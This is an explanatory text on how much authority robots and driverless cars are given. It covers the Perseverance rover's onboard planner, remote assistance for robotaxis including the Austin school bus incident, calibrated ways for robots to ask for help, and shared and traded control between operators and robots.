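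Suppose a drive usually takes 70 minutes but could take 110. With a fixed schedule, the operators would schedule the next activity to start after 110 minutes, so on a typical day the rover would sit idle for 40. Idle time also uses energy, because Perseverance's nuclear power source supplies less power than the rover needs when awake, so the rover has to sleep to recharge its batteries. The Onboard Planner can start the next activity early or put the rover to sleep.

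The planner also responds to unexpected changes in temperature or battery performance and to activities that fail (Waldram, 2025, *Rollout of the Simple Planner*). A 2017 prototype added activities one at a time in order of priority and did not rearrange those already in the schedule. This method can miss the best schedule, but people can more easily predict what it will do.

Operators give a rover more authority when they set less specific goals. The table shows three ways to direct the same day's work.

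| Type of instruction | What operators send | What the rover decides |
|---|---|---|
| Timed sequence | "Warm the motors at 10:00, drive at 11:00, photograph the ridge at 14:00" | Nothing about the schedule |
| Activities with limits | The same activities with priorities, expected durations and the hours in which each may happen | When to warm up, start each activity and sleep |
| Intent | "Survey the ridge for layered rock" | Which activities to carry out, where and when |

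The Onboard Planner works in the second way. It may reschedule activities, but scientists and engineers still choose them. Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that by December 2025 it had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 sols (Martian days). In that time, the rover carried out over 12,000 activities, and the planner revised the schedule about 16 times a day on average. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports a gain of more than 10% in scientific productivity.

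Giving a rover the intent of a scientific campaign, rather than command sequences, might achieve much more. Nesnas and colleagues cite a study in which a rover that worked this way needed 80% fewer sols to complete the campaign and surveyed 267% more locations a week, or about 3.7 times as many.

These results are not directly comparable with the 10% from Mars. The study measured the length of a campaign, and its rover had far more to decide than Perseverance's planner does. Much of a campaign is spent waiting for people to review the latest results and choose the next step, and better scheduling cannot remove those waits. The 10% also comes from years of routine use, while nobody has yet run a Mars mission on intent alone.

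### How the operators' work changes

Operators who send a timed sequence know what the rover should be doing at any minute. With the Onboard Planner, they instead decide which activities matter most and how much each may vary, and afterwards they need to find out what the rover did and why. In a proposal for an autonomous asteroid probe, Nesnas and colleagues count the mission as complete only once the probe has sent back the information needed to trace its decisions.

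Autonomy could save rover operators a lot of work. In *Self-Reliant Rover Design for Increasing Mission Productivity*, Gaines, Russino and colleagues (2018) note that high productivity has often required great effort from the operations team. Perseverance's robotic operations team has also shrunk. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left, a 53.2% reduction according to Maimone and colleagues, and because of budget cuts the team could replace only 40% of them.

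Engineers have to test new decision-making software before a rover may use it. When Perseverance received new driving software in August 2025, they had not finished testing some of its features, so they kept those switched off on Mars. The team had removed motors from the test rover on Earth to measure how long they would last, and the test rover could not drive for months. A staff shortage also slowed the remaining tests.

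### Why space agencies hold back

Nesnas and colleagues list several barriers that have little to do with technology. One is that people's roles would change, which brings a sense of losing control and of losing jobs to machines. The concern about control is partly justified, because operators do give up some control when they send intent. Nesnas and colleagues reply that people would have a different kind of control, since they could still guide the craft and step in when communication allowed.

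Teams competing for a mission also rely on equipment and methods that have already flown because this helps them stay under the cost limit. Autonomous operations would cost more at first, even if they later became cheaper. Teams tend to design missions around what spacecraft can already do, so few missions require more autonomy. As a result, new software has few chances to build the flight record that would make the next team willing to use it.

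A machine's value can make its managers even more careful. Curiosity's team installed 13 small software fixes in the rover's first ten years, about one every nine months, while Perseverance's team has averaged one every 30 months. Maimone and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a requirement that Perseverance still be working when a future lander arrives to collect its samples. Autonomy might help Perseverance achieve more before then, but if a software error disabled the rover, the mission could lose those samples.

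Nesnas and colleagues propose testing broader autonomy on a cheap spacecraft weighing less than 180 kilograms. It would travel to an asteroid near Earth, then approach it, land and move around on the surface by itself. People would set its goals and monitor its performance. The asteroid's weak gravity would let the spacecraft abandon a bad landing and try again. Because the spacecraft would be cheap, engineers could take risks that they could not justify with a rover worth billions.

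The Ingenuity helicopter was only a technology demonstration, so its engineers could use commercial chips that had not been proven in space. They expected no more than five flights, but it made 72. That success encouraged the rover team to look for other uses for the fast processor left over from the helicopter's radio link. Perseverance now uses that processor to help find its own position.

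## Robots that ask a remote person for help

In remote assistance, a robot acts alone and calls a distant person only when it is unsure what to do. The person answers the robot's question or suggests a path but does not steer. Designers can use this arrangement for a robot on a city street because a person can answer within seconds. By contrast, before the Mars rover Perseverance could find its own position, it sometimes waited a day or more for specialists on Earth to work it out.

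The remote person does not have to watch for trouble, because the robot decides when to ask for help. This saves a lot of attention, but it works only if the robot can detect its own uncertainty. In the 2023 Cruise crash, the software misjudged the impact and did not wait for a person to check.

### One request, step by step

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how remote assistance works for their driverless vehicles. Six of them run or develop driverless cars and shuttles, including robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. The seventh, Aurora, has driverless trucks. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the help these trucks receive with the advice a dispatcher gives a human driver.

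A vehicle sends a request for help when its software encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual road closure. Cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, may send a request even when they could confidently proceed, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before sending one. In a pick-up zone with odd traffic controls, for example, a Motional car stops and sends a description of the situation and a plan for getting through it.

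The request then goes to a remote agent. Waymo's system picks an available agent certified for that type of question. The easiest requests are to check whether a car is clean or empty, and harder ones involve finding a path around an obstacle. Zoox's agents can see what the car's software detects and the car's planned actions, and can hear audio from its microphones. Motional's agents have access to the outside cameras and sensors but cannot see the cabin.

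The agent can only answer a yes-or-no question, approve the car's plan or propose another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked lane. The software then checks the answer against the car's current surroundings. In a video that Waymo cites, a car waited to follow a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it, then took the route once the road was clear.

Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests for help themselves before a remote agent replies. If a Waymo car loses its connection, it looks for a safe place to pull over. An Aurora truck that gets no reply might pull off the motorway. A Motional car that nobody can help remotely stays in its minimal risk condition, and the company may send staff to fetch it.

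These arrangements give the remote agent different amounts of authority. May Mobility's agents approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, an arrangement close to level 5 on the ten-level scale. A Waymo car that requests help but then resolves the problem itself and drives on operates at level 7 or higher. But when a car waits for an answer before moving, that answer may determine what it does next, even if the company calls it advice.

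Agents also help after crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out from behind a double-parked car. She reported minor injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car stopped in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo wrote that its cars are built to pull over after a collision whether or not a person confirms it. As the Cruise crash showed, pulling over is safe only if the car has correctly located the person it hit.

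### Where advice ends and driving begins

In remote driving, a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes in real time over a delayed link. In remote assistance, the car's own computer handles that moment-to-moment control. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their agents do not drive vehicles remotely.

Tesla is the exception in letting its operators take direct control as a last resort, for example to move a car that has stopped in a dangerous place. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and the car then limits their speed to 10 miles an hour. They can also "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards.

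Waymo has a similar tool for a car that has stopped in the traffic lane of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo does not count this as remote driving and wrote that nobody had used it outside training. The tool resembles the move-and-wait strategy from the early experiments with robot arms controlled over a delay, since each short movement is slow enough for the operator to see its result before much can go wrong.

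Driving slowly compensates for the delay. If the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator and her command takes as long to get back, a car travels about 2.2 metres at 10 miles an hour before it responds to what she saw, but only about 45 centimetres at 2 miles an hour.

### How a robot can decide when to ask

Many robots now use large language models to interpret instructions, and these models are often confident when they are wrong. A robot that asks for help only when its confidence falls below a fixed number, such as 80%, can therefore fail to ask when it needs to. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called KnowNo, which uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to set the threshold from the model's past performance.

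Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.

To set the threshold, engineers first collect calibration cases, which are situations where they know the right answer. They give each case a score:

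score = 1 − the model's confidence in the right option

A high score means that the model gave the right option little confidence. The engineers then sort the N scores from smallest to largest and choose the error rate ε they will accept. The threshold q is the score in position

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. In a new situation, an option passes if the model's confidence in it is at least 1 − q. The robot acts if exactly one option passes and asks a person if none or several do.

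Say the 90th smallest score is 0.75, so that options pass with a confidence of 0.25 or more.

| Instruction | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.55 (passes) | 0.35 (passes) | Asks which bowl |
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.93 (passes) | 0.03 | Puts the plastic bowl in |

The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, so the right option passes. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly wrong, because a worse model has higher calibration scores, which let more options pass and make the robot ask more often.

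For a task with several steps, Ren and colleagues score the whole sequence by the step where the model had the least confidence in the right option. The target then applies to the whole task rather than to each step.

### What the robots achieved

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous.

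| Test | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, no help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |

Robots using KnowNo chose the right plan at about the target rate, but they needed a lot of help. With a simpler method that added up the model's confidences, they needed even more, asking in 81% of the kitchen trials to reach the same rate of correct plans. With a weaker language model, KnowNo still met the target in a test without the physical robot, but it asked for help 86% of the time.

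The kitchen robot planned more tasks correctly than it completed, because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. The guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses and has a correct description of the objects around it, and if the person always answers correctly.

Later methods address some of these problems. *Introspective Planning* (2024) met the same success targets as KnowNo while asking fewer needless questions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) added a way for the robot to recognise that it cannot do a task. The software predicts the results of ten possible movements, and a language model judges which would fulfil the instruction. If several outcomes pass the threshold, the robot asks the person what they meant. If only the option "none of the above" passes, it asks them to guide the arm by manual control.

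In tests with a real arm, the clarifying questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, or three more successes in 20 trials. A person had to help for about 6% of the steps in one task and 5% in the other, compared with 10% and 6% when people watched the arm and stepped in whenever they saw fit. The new method therefore saved little manual control in the second task, but it spared the person from watching constantly.

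Engineers can use the same calibration for an alarm that goes off when a robot seems about to fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets the alarm's threshold from successful runs, which limits how many good runs trigger a needless call but not how many failures the alarm misses.

### When new situations differ from old ones

All these guarantees require future cases to resemble the calibration cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formal condition for KnowNo as exchangeability, which means that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. If engineers calibrate a delivery robot in summer and snow then covers the kerbs, the condition fails and the 10% target is no longer guaranteed.

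The guarantee is also an average over all the robot's decisions. If one stop in 200 involves a school bus, the robot could make the wrong choice at every school bus and still be right well over 90% of the time. To learn how it handles school buses, engineers would need a separate set of calibration cases that include them.

The true success rate also depends on which cases happen to be in the calibration set. With 99 cases and a target failure rate of 10%, it typically varies by about three percentage points from one set to another. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and tightened the threshold so that they had a 99% chance of drawing a set that met the target.

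An error rate of 10% is tolerable for sorting toy food but not for driving. A target of one error in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration cases, and with exactly that many, the threshold would be the worst score in the set. A single odd case could then make the robot ask for help with almost every decision.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

The seven companies described their triggers only in general terms, and none disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help. They did give some information about staff and delays, partly in answers to follow-up questions, which appear in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The last column of the table shows how far a vehicle travels during each delay at 30 miles an hour.

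| Company | Where its agents work | One-way delay in milliseconds | Distance in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | not given | |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | 1.3–1.9, at worst 6.7 |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back | 4.0 and 1.1 |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | 2.7 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | not given | |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | 2.0 and 3.4 |
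| Zoox | United States | at worst 333 | 4.5 |

Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a car in danger needs guidance, and it cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It concedes that no research or federal standard has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance. In remote assistance, the person's response time matters more than a delay of that size. Waymo wrote that an answer arrives in "a matter of seconds", and in five seconds a car at 30 miles an hour travels 67 metres. An agent can't respond quickly enough to prevent a collision, so the car has to do it alone. A delay can still make an answer out of date if it concerns something that changes fast, such as a gap in traffic.

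Only Waymo uses agents outside the United States. About half of them work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in American road rules and gives the most complex emergencies to a team in the United States.

Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

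Markey's office reports that every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox made the strongest statement, writing that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Tesla was less explicit. Its letter describes limits on what operators can command, such as the speed cap, and says they can take direct control only if the car's software grants it.

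The companies gave different reasons for withholding their request rates. Waymo called them trade secrets and added that the raw number is not material, since its cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility argued that the figures change constantly and can't be compared between companies. Nuro warned that disclosing details of its operations could create security vulnerabilities.

May Mobility has a point about comparison, because one company might count a check for litter on the seats as a request and another might not. But companies could report each type of request separately. Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's plan, which would show how much the cars depend on people better than a raw count. Motional came closest to answering, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. That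 shows the mix of requests changed, but the total number could have risen or fallen.

### How many agents Waymo has

Waymo gave the most detail about its staff. Its *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. The number of active cars per agent is lower because not all the vehicles are on the road at once.

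These figures set an upper limit on how much help the cars can be getting. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars made about 400,000 trips a week. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend an average of only about 1 minute 45 seconds on each trip, so they are not guiding the cars through most of their driving. But if a typical answer takes ten seconds, that is still enough time for about ten answers per trip, so the figures don't establish whether requests are rare.

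Stumpf (2026) reported in October, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, that the fleet had since grown to about 4,000 cars. At the February ratio, 4,000 cars would need about 93 agents on duty and 20,000 would need about 470. Waymo expects to need fewer agents because its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves. If the company cuts staff too far, many cars asking for help at once could overload the agents.

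### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, asked for help and received a wrong answer. The NTSB reconstructed the incident from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on an undivided road to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals. The Waymo car, which had nobody in it, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop.

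Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that the passing cars prompted the robotaxi's question to the remote operator. The NTSB gives only the order of events, so the cause is not certain. The software had correctly decided to stop before it asked.

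Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, which rules out a slow overseas connection. Waymo's median delay to its American centres is 150 milliseconds, and the bus was standing still. Delay could still have played a part if the connection was unusually bad that morning. The NTSB has not described what the agent saw, but flashing lights are dark part of the time, so a still picture or poor video might have misled the agent.

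### Why the car did not reject the answer

The Austin case is a clear counterexample to the claim that the vehicles reject unsafe suggestions. Waymo had told Markey that its cars can refuse a suggested path that is unsafe in current conditions. This check works like the safety monitors that override a robot's controller. If a remote agent proposes a path through a cyclist, the sensors detect the cyclist and the software refuses the path.

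In Austin, nothing blocked the road, but passing the bus was illegal and dangerous because a child might step out. To recognise that danger, the car had to interpret the bus's signals. It had sent this question to the agent because it could not settle it, and a car in that position has little basis for rejecting the answer.

One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show a weakness in the safeguard. The software can use its sensors to check advice about where to drive, but it is much less able to check advice about what something means.

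For such questions, designers could require more agreement for the answer that would do more harm if it were wrong. A wrong "no" put children at risk, while a wrong "yes" would have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left. Waymo could let one agent's answer keep a car stopped but require a second agent to agree before the car passes a possible school bus. The second agent would need to answer without seeing the first one's reply, and perhaps from a different camera, because otherwise both could make the same mistake.

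School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) quotes Waymo's public reply, in which a spokesperson expressed appreciation for the NTSB's work and promised to cooperate but did not address the agent's answer. The company was also testing its cars with the school district's buses to learn more about stop-arm lighting. The article's headline overstates the NTSB's findings, because the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

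### What investigators have found since

Even before the agent's mistake, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on, and the company recalled its software over this in December 2025. Waymo had already updated the software on 17 November and believed that the cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company refused the Austin school district's request to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

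In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman disputes the comparison with human drivers and roughly estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse. Austin's schools have recorded thousands of violations in a school year, most of them by human drivers, but human drivers also encounter far more buses. A fair comparison would need the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus.

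The NTSB later began investigating another Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, as reported in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The agency's 3 March account of the January case is preliminary. Koopman expects a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, or between early 2027 and early 2028. The NTSB can only recommend changes.

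The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, can go further and order a recall. On 9 November 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined what caused these later violations, so it is unclear how many involved a remote agent.

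St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation. Austin's buses have cameras that record passing cars, while Atlanta's reports have depended on people who happened to be watching.

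## Sharing and switching control during a task

Remote agents advise driverless cars without steering them. With other robots, a person can control the motion directly while the robot works, either together with the robot (shared control) or by taking turns with it (traded control). Researchers use the terms adjustable autonomy and sliding autonomy for systems in which the division of control can change during a task.

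### Blending two commands

The simplest way to share a motion is to average what the person and the robot each command:

command = (1 − a) × human input + a × robot input

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person teleoperates the robot, and at 1 her input has no effect. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a general version by Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, in which the robot predicts what the person intends and the weight can change from moment to moment.

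Help towards the wrong goal can be worse than no help, so designers often let *a*, the robot's share of control, rise with the robot's confidence in its prediction of the operator's goal. In an invented example, a robot arm is halfway between two bottles, and the operator starts pushing the joystick left. Each second of pushing left is three times as likely if she wants the left bottle as if she wants the right one, so by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of the left bottle triple every second. The designers set *a* to 2 × confidence − 1, with a maximum of 0.8.

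| Time spent pushing left | Odds of left bottle | Confidence | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 second | 3 to 1 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 2 seconds | 9 to 1 | 90% | 0.8 |
| 3 seconds | 27 to 1 | 96% | 0.8 (the maximum) |

After three seconds she realises that she wants the right bottle and pushes the other way. If she and the robot each command 10 centimetres a second, the arm keeps moving left at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 centimetres a second. Her new input divides the odds by three every second, so the arm moves left for two more seconds and stands still for a third before moving right. Chiou and colleagues report that Dragan and Srinivasa found a similar problem with real users, who performed worse when the robot helped forcefully in the wrong direction and disliked such help. Capping the robot's share below 0.5 would let this operator reverse the arm at once, but would also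 limit how much the robot could help when its prediction was right. Designers can instead give her a separate override.

### Two safe paths and a collision between them

Blending can also fail when both commands are good. Imagine a powered wheelchair moving forward at 1 metre a second towards a pillar 2 metres ahead. The user steers left around it and the chair's software steers right, each at half a metre a second sideways. To clear the pillar, the chair must be at least 0.7 metres to one side when it gets there. Either command alone would take it 1 metre to the side, which is safe. Counting left as positive, the blended command takes it

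(1 − a) × 1 + a × (−1) = 1 − 2a metres to the side

The chair hits the pillar when the weight a is anywhere between 0.15 and 0.85, and at 0.5 it drives straight into it. A weight that rises gradually with confidence could pass through that whole range.

Averaging two good commands works only if every command between them is also good, and here there is a pillar in between. The software could avoid the problem by first planning a path on the side the user has chosen and only then blending. It could also combine goals instead of motor commands and then plan a single path. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, cites a wheelchair that blends the user's instructions with its own objectives, such as safe navigation. A safety filter that checked the blended command would prevent the collision, but it might leave the chair stopped in front of the pillar until either the user or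 the software changed its command.

### A construction robot with preset weights

*A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that drills holes, places brackets and fastens screws on a mock-up of a building's façade. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the arms with hand controllers. The robot blends her commands with its own, using weights that engineers set in advance for each stage of a task. The weights change only at defined events, such as stable contact with the wall, and do not depend on the robot's confidence.

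When commands conflict, the robot follows a fixed order of priority. An emergency stop comes first, then limits on force and workspace, then the operator, and last the robot's own program. The operator can squeeze a grip button to replace the blended command with her own, but the robot still applies the limits. Its hand is limited to 15 centimetres a second under her control and 8 during contact. The emergency stop is the only override while the drill is cutting into the wall.

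Ten people with no experience of this kind of teleoperation each made ten attempts at every task by steering alone and ten with shared control. The robot also made 100 attempts at each task by itself.

| Task | Person steers | Shared control | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling a hole | 53% succeeded | 82% | 96% |
| Placing a bracket | 4% | 81% | 97% |
| Fastening a screw | 3% | 68% | 93% |

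The robot did best alone as long as conditions matched its programming. When Chen and colleagues hid three quarters of the drilling target from view, the success rate of the robot alone fell from 96% to 33%, while the rate under shared control fell only from 82% to 73%. With other moving objects in the workspace, the robot alone succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 74% under shared control. When the disruption was milder, such as a target only a quarter hidden, the robot alone still did better. Adding an operator therefore raised the success rate only when the robot had poor information about the wall.

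Which steps the person performed mattered more than how many. In the main drilling test, people chose the target, brought the drill close and withdrew it, while the robot aligned the drill and made the hole. The holes were off perpendicular by 2.2 degrees on average. In a separate test, people again performed three of the five steps, but they aligned the drill and the robot withdrew it. The average error rose to 12.2 degrees, and the success rate was 72%. Operators had less freedom to recover from mistakes in the second test, which may explain part of the lower success rate.

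The person and the robot led different steps, so these results are better evidence for dividing a job sensibly than for blending control. The operators were also beginners, and experts might have narrowed the gap.

### Who may start a switch

In traded control, only the operator or the robot drives at any one time. This avoids the collisions that can occur when a system averages their two paths around an obstacle. Designers have to decide who can start a switch. If either can, researchers call the arrangement mixed initiative.

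| Who may switch | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | She knows when her aims have changed | She may be too busy, or out of contact, when the robot needs to take over |
| Robot alone | She does not have to think about switching | She cannot correct a bad switch |
| Either | Each can step in when the other is struggling | Each can undo the other's switch |

*Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) compared two of these arrangements, using three robots that joined beams into a square frame. In one, the operator could help only when the system asked, and otherwise did another task with her screens off. In the other, she watched throughout and could also step in at any time. Two experienced users each made 48 attempts at attaching a beam.

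Teleoperation took the two users 729 to 911 seconds on average, while every arrangement with some autonomy took 437 to 492. The robots succeeded 75% of the time on their own, and the users succeeded 96% of the time by teleoperation. Both mixed arrangements were generally between these two in reliability and close to the robots' speed. The users disagreed about which arrangement was less work, and one found it frustrating to wait for requests. Sellner and colleagues had hoped to test newcomers too, but after 14 hours of training the newcomers were still three times slower than experts.

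The system decided whom to assign by comparing expected times:

expected time = P × time if the attempt succeeds + (1 − P) × (time if it fails + time to finish afterwards)

P is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose a robot needs 60 seconds to dock a beam and succeeds 75% of the time. A failed attempt takes 120 seconds, and the operator then needs 110 seconds to do the job. Letting the robot try first takes 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 230 = 102.5 seconds on average, slightly less than the operator's 110, so the robot goes first. One failure makes another more likely. If P drops to 40%, letting the robot try again would take 162 seconds on average, so the system asks the operator to do the job.

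This calculation made it hard for the operator to give control back. If she tried, the system repeated the comparison, usually reached the same answer and returned the task to her. The system could also reclaim a task when she took much longer than usual, because operators rarely gave up control voluntarily. It measured time well but could not detect that she was unwilling to do the task.

### When both sides could take control

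Chiou and colleagues tested mixed initiative on a wheeled robot that an operator could either drive with a joypad or send to a point on a map. Their switching software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would achieve on the same map. Brief dips are normal, so it kept a running average of the shortfall:

new average = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × old average

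In the first version, an average shortfall in speed above 0.07 metres a second switched control to whichever side was not driving. The software counted a stationary robot as 0.1 metres a second short, so a robot that stopped suddenly would trigger a switch after 20 measurements. In a pilot test, this version switched too often to be practical. The next version sorted the shortfall into overlapping grades, from small to large, and never switched while the robot was reversing, because a driver who reverses is often trying to free a stuck robot.

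Sixteen people used this version to drive a simulated robot through an arena and back. The researchers hampered the robot in one area by adding noise to its laser scanner, and hampered the operator in another by having her judge whether pairs of drawings showed the same object from different angles. They compared the results with the same people's results from seven months earlier, when only the operator could switch control.

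The second experiment used a real robot in a university building, with 12 participants, eight of whom had been in the first. They searched three areas for hazard signs and for victims, represented by a toy meerkat (alive) and a teddy bear (dead). A box not on the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and the wireless signal was weak in one office. Participants rated their workload on a questionnaire.

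| Experiment | Who could switch | Average time | Switches per run | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Operator | 419 seconds | 10.4 | 44 |
| Simulated | Software | 392 seconds | 3.1 | 29 |
| Simulated | Either | 374 seconds | 13.6 | 33 |
| Real | Nobody (teleoperation) | 366 seconds | none | 39 |
| Real | Operator | 328 seconds | 9.1 | 26 |
| Real | Either | 350 seconds | 15.1 | 30 |

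Mixed initiative was fastest in the simulation, but the software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and for four people it started none. So few switches are unlikely to explain the whole gain of 44 seconds. Practice may also have contributed, because everyone had already driven the course in the earlier study. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) point out in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, the published version of the study, that people could not have benefited from practice at switching when only the software could switch. However, people could still have become better at driving and at comparing the drawings.

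In the building, the researchers varied the order of the three modes so that practice could not favour any one of them. Letting the operator switch was clearly better than teleoperation. Mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to conflicts over control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software's goal was still the centre of the room, so it detected a lack of progress and switched to autonomous driving. The operators had not finished, so they took control back. The software had to wait a couple of seconds after each switch before starting another, but this did not prevent the conflicts. Consistent with this explanation, operators themselves made about 11.7 switches per run, compared with 9.1 when the software could not interfere.

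Runs in which the software switched more often took longer. The conflicts may have slowed people down, or the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already slow. Participants said they generally trusted the software but sometimes found it intrusive. Chiou and colleagues suggest that software should predict when an operator has changed her goal. They also propose letting the operator and the software negotiate a switch, so that an operator might refuse to give up control mid-manoeuvre and the software might require a handover in a critical situation.

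### Knowing who is in control

Frequent switching also makes mode confusion more likely, in which a person acts as if a machine were in one mode when it is in another. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators could not establish the cause for certain, but one of the most likely explanations they found was that the crew had confused two autopilot modes. The setting "33" meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute, in one mode and a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute in the other. Airbus later changed the display to show the descent rate with four digits, so the two settings no longer looked alike.

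When a robot can switch modes by itself, an operator can be wrong about the mode even if she remembers every button she pressed. She may release the joystick because she thinks the robot is driving, or push it and wonder why nothing happens.

Chiou and colleagues' software announced each switch it made with an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen. Operators in the building still became unsure what to do as control went back and forth. Announcing the mode was not enough because the operator and the robot had different goals. A better display would also show where the robot is heading, why it took control and what would make it switch again. An operator who read "returning to the centre of the room, no progress for 5 seconds" could change the goal instead of competing with the robot for control.

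Controls can also show the operator which mode is active. On Chen and colleagues' robot, the arms follow the operator's hands only while she squeezes the grip, so she can feel whether she is in control without looking at a display.

### Choosing a rock by looking at it

An interface can also show what the robot is about to do before it moves. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this with a simulated arm that collects rocks on the Moon. The operator looks at a rock, and the software highlights the one it has identified. If she presses a button, the highlight changes colour and the arm picks up the rock. She chooses where to put it in the same way. The button is needed because people look at many things they do not want picked up.

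Sixteen people moved rocks with this system and with a joystick, sometimes while responding to spoken alerts about oxygen or temperature.

| | Joystick | Gaze and button |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per rock | 47.7 seconds | 18.4 seconds |
| Workload (0–100) | 32.5 | 18.3 |
| Rocks placed in a 30-centimetre square | 100% | 100% |
| Rocks placed in a 10-centimetre square | 93.8% | 87.5% |
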